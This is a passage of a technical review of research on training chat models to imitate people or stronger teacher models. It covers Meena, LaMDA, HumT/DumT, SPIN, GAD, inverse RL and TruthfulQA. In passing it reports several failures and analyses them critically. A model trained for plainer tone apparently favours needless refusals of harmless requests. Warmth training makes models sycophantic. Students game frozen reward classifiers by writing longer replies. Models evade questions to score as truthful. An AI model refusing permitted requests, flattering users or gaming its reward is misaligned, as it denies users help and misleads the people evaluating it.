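Google's Meena chatbot did a lot to make the idea attractive. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained a 2.6-billion-parameter model only to predict the next token in 40 billion words of public social media conversation. Crowdworkers chatted with different versions of the model and marked whether each reply was sensible and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. Each version's score was the average of its percentages of sensible and specific replies, and perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.93). The version with the lowest perplexity scored 72%, compared with 86% for people, and the researchers suggested that lowering perplexity further might close the gap.

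The question about specificity was meant to catch evasive bots. A bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" scored 70% for sensibleness, while DialoGPT, a real chatbot, scored 62%. But none of the simple bot's replies were specific, so the average of its two scores was only 35%.

Meena's correlation is weak evidence about helpfulness, because Adiwardana and colleagues designed the score as a proxy for human likeness. Across chatbots, the score correlated almost perfectly with direct judgements of whether replies looked human (R² 0.96). The result therefore shows that models that predict people better also sound more like them. The fixed set of test conversations left out questions such as how fast a cheetah is, as well as basic arithmetic. The versions of Meena also differed in size and length of training, so the better ones may have been more capable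 overall.

Google's next chatbot, LaMDA, provides a better test. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes models with up to 137 billion parameters, trained on dialogue and web text. Larger models gave more sensible, specific and interesting replies, and their factual claims were somewhat better supported, but they were hardly any safer. The researchers expected this because the training text contained both safe and unsafe replies. Further training on crowdworkers' annotations improved all of these measures, although the annotated data was less than 0.001% of the size of the original training data.

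Both versions of the largest model then played two roles, Mount Everest (to teach facts about the mountain) and a music recommender. Crowdworkers counted a reply as helpful if it was useful and a search confirmed its information. They counted it as fitting the role if it looked like something an agent in that role would say, which is a loose measure of likeness.

| Agent | Helpful | Fits the role |
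|---|---|---|
| Everest, predicting text only | 18% | 85% |
| Everest, with further training | 65% | 91% |
| Music, predicting text only | 31% | 84% |
| Music, with further training | 57% | 89% |

The text-only models were nearly as convincing in their roles but far less helpful. When someone asked the text-only model playing Mount Everest how tall it was, part of its reply was "Do you think I'm just going to give you my vitals or something?" A person pretending to be a mountain might well say that, but it doesn't answer the question.

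Part of LaMDA's improvement came from imitation. Crowdworkers looked up the model's claims with a search tool and corrected its replies, and the model learned to copy their searches and corrections. The comparison therefore isn't evidence against imitating people who are trying to be accurate.

Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred InstructGPT, which was trained on demonstrations and then on ratings, to a model trained only on demonstrations 73.4% of the time. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports that training on demonstrations increased labellers' preference for the model's answers by more than a 30-fold increase in model size would have, and that training on ratings added more than a further 130-fold increase would have. However, it found little or no improvement from GPT-3 to InstructGPT on other language benchmarks.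 The gain still went beyond manner, since InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time on tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

All three studies are now mainly of historical interest, because their models were much weaker than current assistants and developers now use both demonstrations and ratings. Lambert describes fine-tuning on instructions as standard in many training pipelines, and developers commonly follow it with preference training.

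### HumT, a score for human-like tone

More recent work has examined whether users like assistants to sound human. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, score a text by asking whether it is more likely to follow "he said" or "she said" than "it said". If G is the probability that GPT-2 gives to a piece of text, the score for a reply s is

HumT(s) = ln [ (G("He said" + s) + G("She said" + s)) / G("It said" + s) ].

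Suppose, using invented numbers, that GPT-2 gives "Hello!" a probability of 3 in a million after "He said", 2 in a million after "She said" and 4 in a million after "It said". The ratio of the first two combined to the third is 5/4, so the score is ln 1.25, or about 0.22. Computer code would typically score below zero. The calculation uses only the first 300 characters, so for a long answer it includes the opening pleasantries but leaves out most of the content.

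To check the score, four students familiar with the project labelled 60 model outputs and 60 web texts as more likely to come from a human-like or a non-human-like source. They agreed well with one another (a Fleiss' kappa above 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the texts they labelled human-like had significantly higher scores. Text written by people also scored higher than model replies to the same prompts.

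HumT measures tone, not divergence from human conversation. It doesn't compare a model's replies with human ones, so a model that opened every message with "I love you!" could score highly while being very far from P. Cheng and colleagues treat "Hi! How can I help you?" as more human-like than "State your query", although hardly anyone would greet a friend with either. Training on divergence might even remove some phrases that raise HumT, such as "happy to help!", which is more typical of assistants than of people chatting. Results with HumT are therefore only partial evidence on this question.

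### What users preferred

The researchers applied HumT to more than 400,000 examples, including five datasets that record which of two replies someone preferred. Three were built for preference training (SHP, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback), and two came from people using chatbots (LMSys and PRISM). In all five, the preferred replies had a significantly less human-like tone on average.

The differences were small. The largest was in PRISM, where the average scores were 0.04 for preferred replies and 0.08 for rejected ones. The paper prints these the other way round, presumably by mistake, since that contradicts its conclusion. A gap of 0.04 means the ratio of "he or she said" to "it said" was roughly 4% lower for the preferred replies, since e^0.04 is about 1.04. Cheng and colleagues call the differences conceptually as well as statistically significant, because so many other things affect which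 reply people choose. But with this many examples, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

Preferences about tone also varied by topic. For greetings in PRISM, the preferred replies were 3% more human-like, though this could be chance. In LMSys, the preferred replies were less human-like in all ten topics, and the difference was significant in all but maths. Preferences in PRISM didn't vary significantly with race, gender, age or familiarity with language models.

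These comparisons don't show that users disliked the tone itself. The two replies often came from different models, and in three of the paper's six example pairs, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or an early Claude beat a smaller open model. Users may have chosen the better answer, which happened to have a plainer tone.

### DumT, training for a less human-like tone

Changing the tone of a single model is a better test. Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct by direct preference optimization on 500 pairs in which the preferred reply also had the lower HumT, a method they call DumT. They trained a control model on 500 randomly chosen preference pairs. The DumT model's replies had a significantly less human-like tone than those of both the original model and the control.

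To check that performance hadn't suffered, they used RewardBench, which measures how often a model rates the better of two answers higher. Guessing would score 0.50. The table gives the overall score and the scores on four of the benchmark's 23 subsets.

| Test | Original | Control | DumT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Maths reasoning | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| General instructions, easy pairs | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
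| Refusing dangerous requests | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Answering harmless requests that sound dangerous | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 |

The researchers conclude that DumT reduces human-like tone without sacrificing performance, but the subset scores make this doubtful. On easy general instructions, DumT nearly always rated the worse answer higher. Most of this drop in score also occurred in the control, so it came from the preference training rather than the selection for tone. The last row is more worrying, because the control kept its score while DumT fell to chance. Selecting for a less human-like tone may have made the model favour needless refusals.

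Some of the improvements are also questionable. In the maths subset, 94% of the wrong answers contain the word "I" and almost none of the correct ones do, so a model can score well by ranking answers that contain "I" lower, without being any better at maths. RewardBench also tests how a model ranks other models' answers, so a high score doesn't show that the model writes good ones.

For the human test, Cheng and colleagues chose 500 prompts on which the tone of DumT and the original model differed noticeably, about 30% of the prompts they had set aside. Three people judged each pair of responses, and the majority preferred DumT for 40% of the prompts and the original for 36%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. DumT's lead was largest on PRISM, at 44% to 35%, and almost disappeared on UltraFeedback, at 38% to 37%. The test also compared DumT with the original model rather than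 the control, so even a clear win might have come from preference training in general.

Participants who preferred DumT often said it was less wordy or gave more detail. Others objected to an assistant claiming feelings, and one disliked "the AI implying that it's sorry since they do not feel things". People who preferred the original called it friendly, personable or engaging. The researchers also tried prompting a model to sound less human, but people disliked its responses as too robotic. These findings suggest that an assistant can drop some pleasantries without losing users' approval, but they don't establish that doing so makes it more helpful.

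### Experiments that made chatbots more human

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,400 people in six countries to different versions of a chatbot based on GPT-4o. All participants knew they were talking to an AI. The most human-like version had a name, used emojis and informal language, varied its response speed, showed empathy and asked friendly follow-up questions.

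On a five-point scale, people rated this version 0.39 points more human-like than the plainest version. They also sent it more messages, by a quarter of a standard deviation, but didn't find it more intelligent or competent. In a game where they could entrust up to 100 points to the chatbot, people entrusted practically the same amount to both versions, and the experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

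Users who send more messages aren't necessarily getting more help, since someone who needs six messages to get an answer is worse off than someone who needs two. The conversations lasted about four minutes, covered everyday topics such as food, and involved no task, so the experiment couldn't measure task success.

The effects also seemed to vary by country. Brazilian participants reported more trust in the human-like chatbot and more interest in using it again, while Japanese participants reported less of both for a version that had the human-like design but not the added warmth. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, and the researchers treat these differences as exploratory.

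In a separate survey of 1,100 people by the same team, 76% said they would prefer a chatbot more human-like than the one they had just used. This seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding, probably because the two studies measured different things. When asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% of people mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% whether the chatbot understood their perspective, and 23% its response speed. HumT measures none of these. A user could easily want a chatbot that follows a conversation better and says "happy to help!" less often.

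Some attempts to seem human backfire. In *CompanionSim* (2026), a study of simulated companion chatbots, US participants liked and trusted chatbots less, and found them less human-like, when they made claims about their relationship with the user. But disclaimers about being an AI also made chatbots less likable and lowered trust in their competence.

Warmth can also make a model less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that such training makes models more sycophantic too, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. The training replies were rewritten under instructions to add empathy, reassurance and an informal style but keep every factual detail the same. If the rewriting followed these instructions, the loss of reliability didn't come from new errors in the training replies. But warmth is only one feature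 of human conversation, and many human replies are curt.

These experiments changed tone, warmth or presentation. None of them trained an assistant to diverge less from human conversation and then measured how well it completed tasks, so they give only indirect evidence about the methods in the earlier sections.

### A test for helpfulness and mimicry

A developer could run the missing experiment as follows:

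1. Make two copies of the same assistant. Train one to match human replies. Train the other, the control, for the same number of steps on the same replies rewritten in the assistant's usual style, with the facts unchanged. Both copies then see the same information.
2. Give both copies tasks they haven't trained on, with answers that someone can check. Include some that take several turns, and score only whether the task was completed correctly.
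3. Have people bring their own questions and choose which reply helped them more, without knowing which copy wrote it. Check whether the result holds for replies of similar length.
4. Measure likeness on new conversations, using a measure that played no part in training, such as a newly trained classifier. HumT can be an additional check on tone.

The table compares the copy trained for likeness with the control.

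| Likeness | Task score | Preference | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Up | Training for likeness helped |
| Up | Up | Down | The assistant solves more tasks, but users dislike its manner, perhaps because it is too brief |
| Up | Down | Up | It is a better mimic and a worse assistant, and users haven't noticed the errors or don't mind them |
| Up | Down | Down | It has picked up people's limitations along with their style |
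| Down | Up | Up | Training taught it something useful, but likeness wasn't the reason |
| Down | Up | Down | It became more capable but more stilted |
| Down | Down | Up | Users are responding to something else, such as flattery |
| Down | Down | Down | Training damaged the assistant, so the experiment can't settle whether likeness helps |

If likeness rises and the other two scores stay level, the training has changed only the style, provided the test was large enough to detect a difference in those scores. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, DumT won about 200 prompts and the original about 180. If that margin reflects a real preference among users, a test would need about 2,800 prompts with a clear winner to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

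It also helps to train several copies of the assistant with different weights on human likeness, because testing only the most human-like copy could miss an improvement at a lower weight. A small weight might raise the task score by making the assistant follow a conversation more closely, while a large one might lower the score by teaching the assistant to say "I don't know" as often as people do.

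## Matching expert demonstrations or a stronger model

Training a model to match ordinary conversation doesn't necessarily make it more capable, since the people in those conversations may know less than the model does. The same training could make it more capable if the target is better than the model. In the three-reply example, taking P only from experts made the helpful model the closer match. Expert replies are expensive to collect in bulk, so researchers usually train on the replies of a stronger language model instead. They call this *distillation*, the stronger model the *teacher*, and the model in training the *student*.

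Most of these studies therefore test whether the training method passes ability from the target to the model. They can't show whether human conversation, as a target, contains the ability an assistant needs.

The methods for matching human conversation can be used almost unchanged to match expert demonstrations or a stronger model, called the teacher. Companies often sell access to a model's text without its token probabilities, so developers have only samples from the teacher, just as they have only samples of human conversation. Fine-tuning on the teacher's replies lowers the forward KL from the teacher and is the simple baseline that a more elaborate method has to beat.

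### Self-play fine-tuning

In *self-play fine-tuning* (SPIN), a model learns to prefer a reference reply to its own earlier reply. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start with a model that has already had ordinary fine-tuning on the reference replies. Each round has three steps:

1. The model answers prompts from its fine-tuning data.
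2. Each reference reply becomes the preferred half of a pair, and the model's own reply becomes the rejected half.
3. The model trains on the pairs with essentially the same loss as DIAL, using the previous round's model as Q_ref.

DIAL needs a discriminator to choose the preferred reply. SPIN always prefers the reference reply, even when the model's own is better. If training finds the best solution, each reply's probability changes by the rule

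new probability ∝ old probability × (reference probability / old probability)^(1/λ),

where λ plays the same part as β in DPO. Suppose the model says "no worries" 90% of the time, the references say it 60% of the time, and λ is 2. The model's rate falls to 79% after one round and 70% after two. Once it reaches 60%, the ratio is 1 and further rounds change nothing.

Chen and colleagues applied four rounds of SPIN to a seven-billion-parameter model. Its average on a leaderboard of six tests rose from 58.14 to 63.16, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of chat answers, rose from 5.94 to 6.78. The first round added 2.66 points to the leaderboard average and the second added 1.32, but by the fourth the gains had almost stopped. Two more passes of ordinary fine-tuning on the same data added less than one point.

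These gains are now dated, and they come from imitating chatbots rather than people. The paper calls the reference replies human, but according to its description of the data, OpenAI's Turbo models produced the dialogues. In one example, a user asks how commuters in Southampton usually travel, and the reference reply begins "I don't have access to current data". Before training, the model invented exact percentages for cars, buses, bikes and walking. After one round of SPIN, it left them out and said that it didn't have the latest statistics, a chatbot habit that was useful in this case.

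### A discriminator between student and teacher

*Generative adversarial distillation* (GAD) uses the adversarial loop to train a student model to match a teacher model's replies instead of people's. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) collected GPT-5-Chat's replies to 200,000 prompts from a chatbot log and trained five students with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

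During the first pass through the data, GAD fine-tunes the student in the ordinary way and trains a discriminator to score the teacher's reply to each prompt above the student's. The discriminator is a copy of the student with an extra output for the score. In the next two passes, that score becomes the student's reward, and the discriminator keeps training on the student's latest replies. An optimal discriminator's score is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability for a reply to the student's, plus a constant for each prompt, so GAD lowers reverse KL for the same reason as the log-odds reward.

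GPT-4o compared each reply with its own reference answer, and a score of 50 means the two were equally good. The table shows scores for two of the students on held-out prompts from the log and on Dolly, a set of instructions that wasn't used in training.

| Student and test | Before | Fine-tuning | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, chatbot log | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Dolly | 47.6 | 47.2 | 48.5 |
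| Qwen2.5-14B, chatbot log | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Dolly | 49.1 | 48.2 | 50.4 |

The score differences are larger than they look. If the reference answer gets 8 out of 10, a score of 49.2 means the student got about 7.7, and 50.8 means it got about 8.3. GAD beat fine-tuning for all five students on all four test sets. Human annotators also preferred GAD, which won more than half of the comparisons and lost fewer than 30% in almost every match-up.

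GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7 on the chatbot log, slightly below the larger student. A perfect copy would have tied with its teacher, so either the difference is noise or GPT-4o gave higher scores for something that the student did more than GPT-5-Chat. The researchers also used GPT-4o scores to choose which saved version of each student to report, which probably raised the results of both training methods a little.

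Copying the teacher's wording more closely evidently didn't make the answers better. The fine-tuned student shared more short word sequences with the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, than the GAD student did, but its answers scored lower.

GAD's results also depend on how the discriminator is trained. When Ye and colleagues froze the discriminator, the student began writing replies of up to 1,300 tokens after about 300 steps, much as UserLM-2.0 had. Without the discriminator's early training, the 7B student scored 49.0 on the chatbot log, below plain fine-tuning. Using an ordinary classification loss for the discriminator cut the 3B student's lead over fine-tuning from 1.4 points to 0.4.

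### Later tests of GAD

Two studies from September 2026 repeated the comparison and found a less consistent advantage for GAD. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) trained the same 7B student on GPT-5-Chat replies that the GAD researchers had released. GAD's average lead over fine-tuning across the four test sets was 1.65 points in the original study. In the new study, which used three other language models as judges, the lead was 0.5, 0.1 and 1.9 points.

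*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used four students with 1 to 3 billion parameters. With GPT-5 as the teacher, GAD had a higher average score than fine-tuning in 14 of 16 comparisons. But its win rate against the reference answers was higher than fine-tuning's in only eight, equal in one and lower in seven. With another teacher, Doubao-Seed-2.0, GAD had the higher win rate in all 12 comparisons. GAD therefore usually beats fine-tuning on the same replies, but the margin depends heavily on the teacher, the student and the judge.

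Both groups also tried to improve the discriminator. Ma and colleagues keep the latest 4,096 comparisons in a pool and draw half of each discriminator batch from it. The student still learns only from its new replies. In their example, the teacher gives reply A 80% of the time and reply B 20%, while the current student does the reverse. A discriminator trained only on current replies would score A 2.77 higher than B. If recent versions of the student gave each reply half the time, the pool reduces the difference to 2.01, so one unusual batch has less effect on the reward.

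The pool also introduces a bias. Suppose the student reaches the teacher's rates of 80% and 20% while the pool is still evenly split. The discriminator then scores A higher than B by 0.77, although the student already matches the teacher. The pool covers only about 16 training steps, so this bias should fade quickly.

Across two students and three judges, the pool raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD. Scores improved in all 24 combinations of student, judge and test set, though these overlap too much to count as 24 separate tests. Ma and colleagues used only language models as judges, so people may not notice the difference. The pool also made the discriminator steadier. In one run, the number of times its accuracy fell below chance dropped from six to one.

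Cui and colleagues point out that the discriminator learns to rank the teacher's reply above the student's, but the student learns from differences among the scores of its own eight replies to a prompt. For a given average student score, the discriminator's loss is lowest when all eight replies score the same, leaving the student nothing to learn from. In one GAD run, the scores barely differed in about 8.5% of the groups. Cui and colleagues add a term that pushes the scores towards the spacing of a bell curve, and then enlarge the bigger gaps. This cut the share of nearly flat groups to below 2% and raised the 3B Qwen student's score on the chatbot log from 48.44 to 50.19. Spreading out the scores doesn't show which reply is better, so the method still relies on the discriminator to rank them correctly.

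### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

*Inverse reinforcement learning* searches for a reward under which the demonstrations would be the best behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given a reward and searches for behaviour that earns it. Many rewards meet this condition, including one that gives every reply the same score, so each method needs a further rule for choosing among them. Adversarial methods choose the reward that best separates the demonstrations from the model's own output, so GAD's discriminator is also an inferred reward.

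Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also use a version that needs no discriminator and no generated text. Before each token, a language model computes a number called a *logit* for every possible next token, and turns the logits into probabilities. Let V be the natural logarithm of the sum of e^logit over all the tokens. Adding 5 to every logit raises V by 5 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, so ordinary fine-tuning ignores V. This method uses V as an estimate of how promising the text is so far. The implied reward for a token is then

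r = logit of the token − γ × (V after the token),

where γ is a discount on later tokens. Training minimises the average of −ln Q + λr² over the tokens in the demonstrations. With λ at 0 this is plain fine-tuning. The extra term ties a token's logit to the prospects of the text that follows. With γ at 1, a token with a logit of 2 costs nothing extra if V is 2 afterwards, but 9λ if V is −1.

Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters. Their inverse methods performed as well as standard fine-tuning or better, and produced more varied output. They describe the gains as small for the T5 models, which they tested on school maths and news summaries. People wrote the solutions and summaries in those data sets, so this study comes closest of these to using a human target, though neither data set is conversation.

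### A reward with eight inputs

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, infer a reward that developers can interpret from demonstrations. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the demonstrations, although the title refers to humans. Their method, PARED, reduces each reply to eight numbers covering its helpfulness, harmlessness, topics and length. A larger model supplies the numbers for helpfulness and harmlessness. A simple classifier then learns to distinguish demonstrations from the student model's replies using the eight numbers, their squares and their products. The reward for a reply is the log of the classifier's estimated probability that the reply is a demonstration.

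The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the trained student to the original one, leaving out ties.

| Student and data | Fine-tuning | PARED | Fine-tuning, then PARED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4,000 demonstrations | 79.0% | 72.1% | 85.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 500 demonstrations | 57.9% | 64.6% | 65.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B, 4,000 demonstrations | 50.1% | 51.7% | 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4,000 on other prompts | 56.1% | 71.7% | 66.6% |

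PARED alone did worse than fine-tuning in the main test, about as well on Gemma, and better in the other two comparisons. Adding PARED after fine-tuning helped every time. However, PARED also used the larger model's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, while the fine-tuned students had only the demonstrations. To check how much this mattered, Wiliński and colleagues trained fine-tuned students directly on those ratings. Qwen then scored 73.8% in the main test, well below PARED, but Gemma scored 75.9%, well above it. Using the demonstrations to learn how to weigh the ratings therefore helped Qwen but not Gemma.

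PARED's gain may not come from matching the demonstrations more closely. The student's eight numbers moved closer to those of the demonstrations when PARED started from the original Qwen model, but further away in the reported runs when it started from the fine-tuned model. The student that started from the fine-tuned model still had the highest win rate.

An inferred reward may also be poor at choosing between similar replies. In a separate test, the classifiers ranked a demonstration above an ordinary model's reply in 83% of pairs for adult users and 91% for children. When the researchers used the classifiers to pick the best of 16 replies from the same model, the chosen reply beat a random one only 58% of the time. The 16 replies were often similar, which probably explains part of the difference.

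The simple reward made one failure easy to diagnose. With a frozen classifier, the fine-tuned Qwen student's average reply grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. The classifier eventually ranked the student's replies above the demonstrations in 92% of pairs, and its coefficients showed that it rewarded length. Refitting the classifier during training kept replies near 648 tokens and raised the win rate from 58.1% to 85.8%. Leaving length out of the inputs worked almost as well, with win rates of 83.7% for a frozen classifier and 84.6% for a refitted one.

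### Rewarding a student for passing as its teacher

*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026), a study from October, does without both the discriminator and the teacher's replies. The student is Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and the teacher is DeepSeek V4 Flash. The researchers trained a separate student for each of four tasks whose answers a program can check: CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions), GSM8K (school maths), KodCode (Python programs) and Spider (database queries). The training works as follows:

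1. The student writes four answers to each of 1,000 questions, and does so again on a second pass.
2. The teacher sees the question and one answer, and a prompt asks whether it wrote that answer. For Spider, the prompt asks whether it would plausibly have written it.
3. If p is the probability of "yes" as a share of "yes" and "no" together, the reward is ln p.
4. Answers that beat the average of their group of four become more likely.

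Except on Spider, the teacher's prompt also includes an instruction not to judge whether the answer is better in general. The teacher stays fixed throughout, like the judge in Turing-RL, but here the student is also trained to match the teacher. The student never receives a correct answer or a score for correctness.

The table compares this reward with three alternatives by accuracy on held-out questions, averaged over three runs. In the first alternative, the teacher labels each answer correct or incorrect. In the second, the student fine-tunes on the teacher's own answers. In the third, a program checks the student's answers and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

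| Task | Before | Passing as the teacher | Teacher judges correctness | Fine-tuning | Answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 57.9% | 70.3% | 71.7% | 71.3% | 69.0% |
| GSM8K | 55.7% | 68.8% | 68.9% | 68.6% | 71.9% |
| KodCode | 38.8% | 44.3% | 45.7% | 41.6% | 47.0% |
| Spider | 47.9% | 59.8% | 40.6% | 61.6% | 59.0% |

Rewarding the student for passing as its teacher raised accuracy by 12.4, 13.0, 5.4 and 11.9 points, and all 12 runs improved. The gains closed a fifth to a half of the gap between student and teacher. This is clear evidence that a model can become more accurate by learning to pass as a better one, at least when the student is small and the tasks have checkable answers.

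These results don't show that the method is better than the alternatives. Its average was never the highest of the four, and it clearly beat fine-tuning only on KodCode. It beat the answer checker on two tasks, but on CommonsenseQA two of the checker's three runs collapsed into four-token answers that gave only a letter. The low Spider figure for judging correctness comes from one run that scored zero because the student surrounded its queries with text that the scoring program rejected. The other two runs averaged 60.9%. The method's main attraction is that the teacher only has to answer "yes" or "no", which takes far less compute than writing full answers.

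### Why passing as the teacher rewards correct answers

Suppose the teacher is right 90% of the time and the student 50%, and a judge sees equal numbers of answers from each. The judge can tell right from wrong but can't recognise anyone's style. The chance that the teacher wrote a right answer is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 64%. For a wrong answer it is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 17%. The rewards are ln 0.64 = −0.44 and ln 0.17 = −1.79, so training favours right answers although nobody asked about correctness. If a is the teacher's accuracy and s the student's, the difference in log-odds between a right and a wrong answer is

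ln[a/(1 − a)] − ln[s/(1 − s)],

which is 2.20 here. It would be zero if the two were equally accurate, and negative if the student were better.

The reward can work even when the judge is poor at recognising its own answers. On CommonsenseQA, DeepSeek gave its own answers an average probability of only 35% of being its own. This was enough because training compares answers to the same question, so only the order of their scores and the gaps between them matter. A fixed judge also does less harm here than in conversation, because it pushes the student to put all its probability on the top-scoring reply, which is what a developer wants when a maths problem has one right answer.

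To test whether the reward depends on correctness or formatting, the researchers took 100 correct student answers for each task and made each one wrong with a small edit, such as adding 1 to the final number or changing == to !=. Separately, they added a label such as "### Candidate response" at the top. The table shows the average change in ln p.

| Task | Making the answer wrong | Adding a label | Right version scored higher |
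|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 1.25 | 0.67 | 91.5% |
| GSM8K | 2.51 | 0.78 | 98.0% |
| KodCode | 2.81 | 0.60 | 95.0% |
| Spider | 4.28 | 0.57 | 100.0% |

Errors mattered more than the label on every task, but a single fixed label is a weak test of style. The edits to CommonsenseQA and GSM8K answers also changed the final answer but not the reasoning, so the teacher may have been reacting to the contradiction between the two.

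The student's unedited answers provide better evidence. For 71% to 90% of the questions that the student sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, depending on the task, the right answers had the higher average reward. The researchers also measured 22 surface features, such as length and bullet points. In a statistical model of the reward, correctness explained 14% to 20% of the variation beyond what these features explained, while the features explained only 1% to 5% beyond what correctness explained.

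The reward also gives partial credit. When all four programs for a KodCode question failed, the answer checker gave them all zero, but in 62% of pairs the program that passed more of the individual tests had the higher reward. The checker gave all four answers the same reward on 74% to 93% of questions, which almost never happened with ln p, and the student learned nothing from those questions.

The teacher seems to judge much the same thing whether it is asked "is this yours?" or "is this right?", since its two sets of scores had rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.89. Scores from the correctness question identified right answers better on CommonsenseQA and GSM8K, and about equally well on the other two benchmarks, so a developer who wants correct answers might as well use that question.

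The reward can also rise without any gain in correctness. On Spider, the average probability the teacher assigned to having written the student's wrong queries itself rose from 36–40% on the first pass to 47–49% on the second. In another experiment, the researchers used GPT-5 Mini as the teacher, asked it ten times whether it had written each answer, and based the reward on the number of "yes" verdicts. With one run per task, accuracy rose by 13.3 points on CommonsenseQA, 6.9 on KodCode and 15.6 on Spider, but fell by 22.7 on GSM8K. GPT-5 Mini had attributed 85% of the student's maths answers to itself from the start, so the student had little left to learn from its verdicts. The student had also begun writing its final answers in a format that the scoring program rejected, so its maths may have declined less than its score did.

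All of this depends on the teacher being right more often than the student. In the three-reply example, the student is right more often, since model B answers helpfully 98% of the time and people 30%. A perfect judge of whether a person or model B wrote a reply would put the chance that a person wrote it at 23% for a helpful answer, 98% for "I don't know" and 95% for a wrong answer. Training model B to pass as human would therefore reward it for saying "I don't know" and for giving wrong answers.

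## Errors and evasions learned from people

A model that matches people will also make their mistakes, but a mistake that looks human doesn't always come from faithful copying. Suppose that when someone asks what happens if you smash a mirror, 40% of people mention seven years of bad luck. The other 60% say that it breaks, in thirty different wordings used 2% of the time each. A chatbot could repeat the superstition for any of these reasons:

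- *Matching*: the model gives the superstition 40% of the time, as people do.
- *Exaggeration*: the model gives it more often than people do, say 55% of the time.
- *Selection*: the model's probabilities match people's exactly, but the system always sends the most probable reply. That reply is the superstition, because no single wording of the truth has more than 2%.

To find the cause of a fault, a developer can compare how often it appears in people's replies, in unrestricted samples from the model, and in the replies the system sends. If the samples show the fault about as often as people's replies do, fitting the same conversations more closely won't help, so the developer has to change the conversations or add a separate reward. If the samples show it more often than people's replies do, a closer fit does help. If the fault is more common in the sent replies than in the samples, the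 developer can change how replies are chosen without retraining the model. Few studies measure all three rates, so the cause is often uncertain.

### Imitative falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) defines an *imitative falsehood* as a false answer that has a high probability in a model's training text. GPT-3's answer of 14812 for the product of 1241 and 123 was an ordinary error, since people don't write that. A model that predicts its training text better should make fewer ordinary errors but more imitative falsehoods.

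TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, on subjects from health and law to conspiracy theories. The researchers tested an initial batch on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 without testing them on the model. An answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false, so "no comment" is true. The researchers therefore also judged whether each answer was informative.

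| Who answered | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, with a "helpful" prompt | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million | 43.6% | 54.3% | 10.3% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 26.8% | 90.0% | 18.2% |
| A person | 94% | about 93% | 87% |

The larger models gave fewer true answers, but part of the smaller models' advantage came from saying very little. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The larger models in the table gave more answers that were both true and informative. Evasion can't fully explain the smaller models' advantage, because the larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which scored only the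 probability they gave to the supplied true and false answers.

Odd phrasing could also have caused the wrong answers, so Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these controls, and paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. Both results suggest that the models had learned the misconceptions.

The experiment doesn't show whether the models repeated falsehoods more often than people do, because nobody counted how often each falsehood appears in the training text. The human score comes from one participant who could use the internet, so it doesn't represent the people who wrote that text. The models always chose the most probable token, so they could have given a common misconception as their answer every time.

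The "helpful" prompt raised the share of true answers by almost 38 percentage points, but the share that were both true and informative rose by only 3. Most of the improvement came from replacing errors with evasions. A developer who rewards true answers should therefore also reward informative ones, or the model may learn to avoid questions.

Later models no longer show the original pattern. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 update to the benchmark, reports that the most capable models now tend to score highest. It describes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model tested, as probably close to human level, and much stronger models have appeared since. Even base models now seem to improve with size, possibly because larger models are better at recognising when the surrounding text calls for a factual answer rather than folklore.

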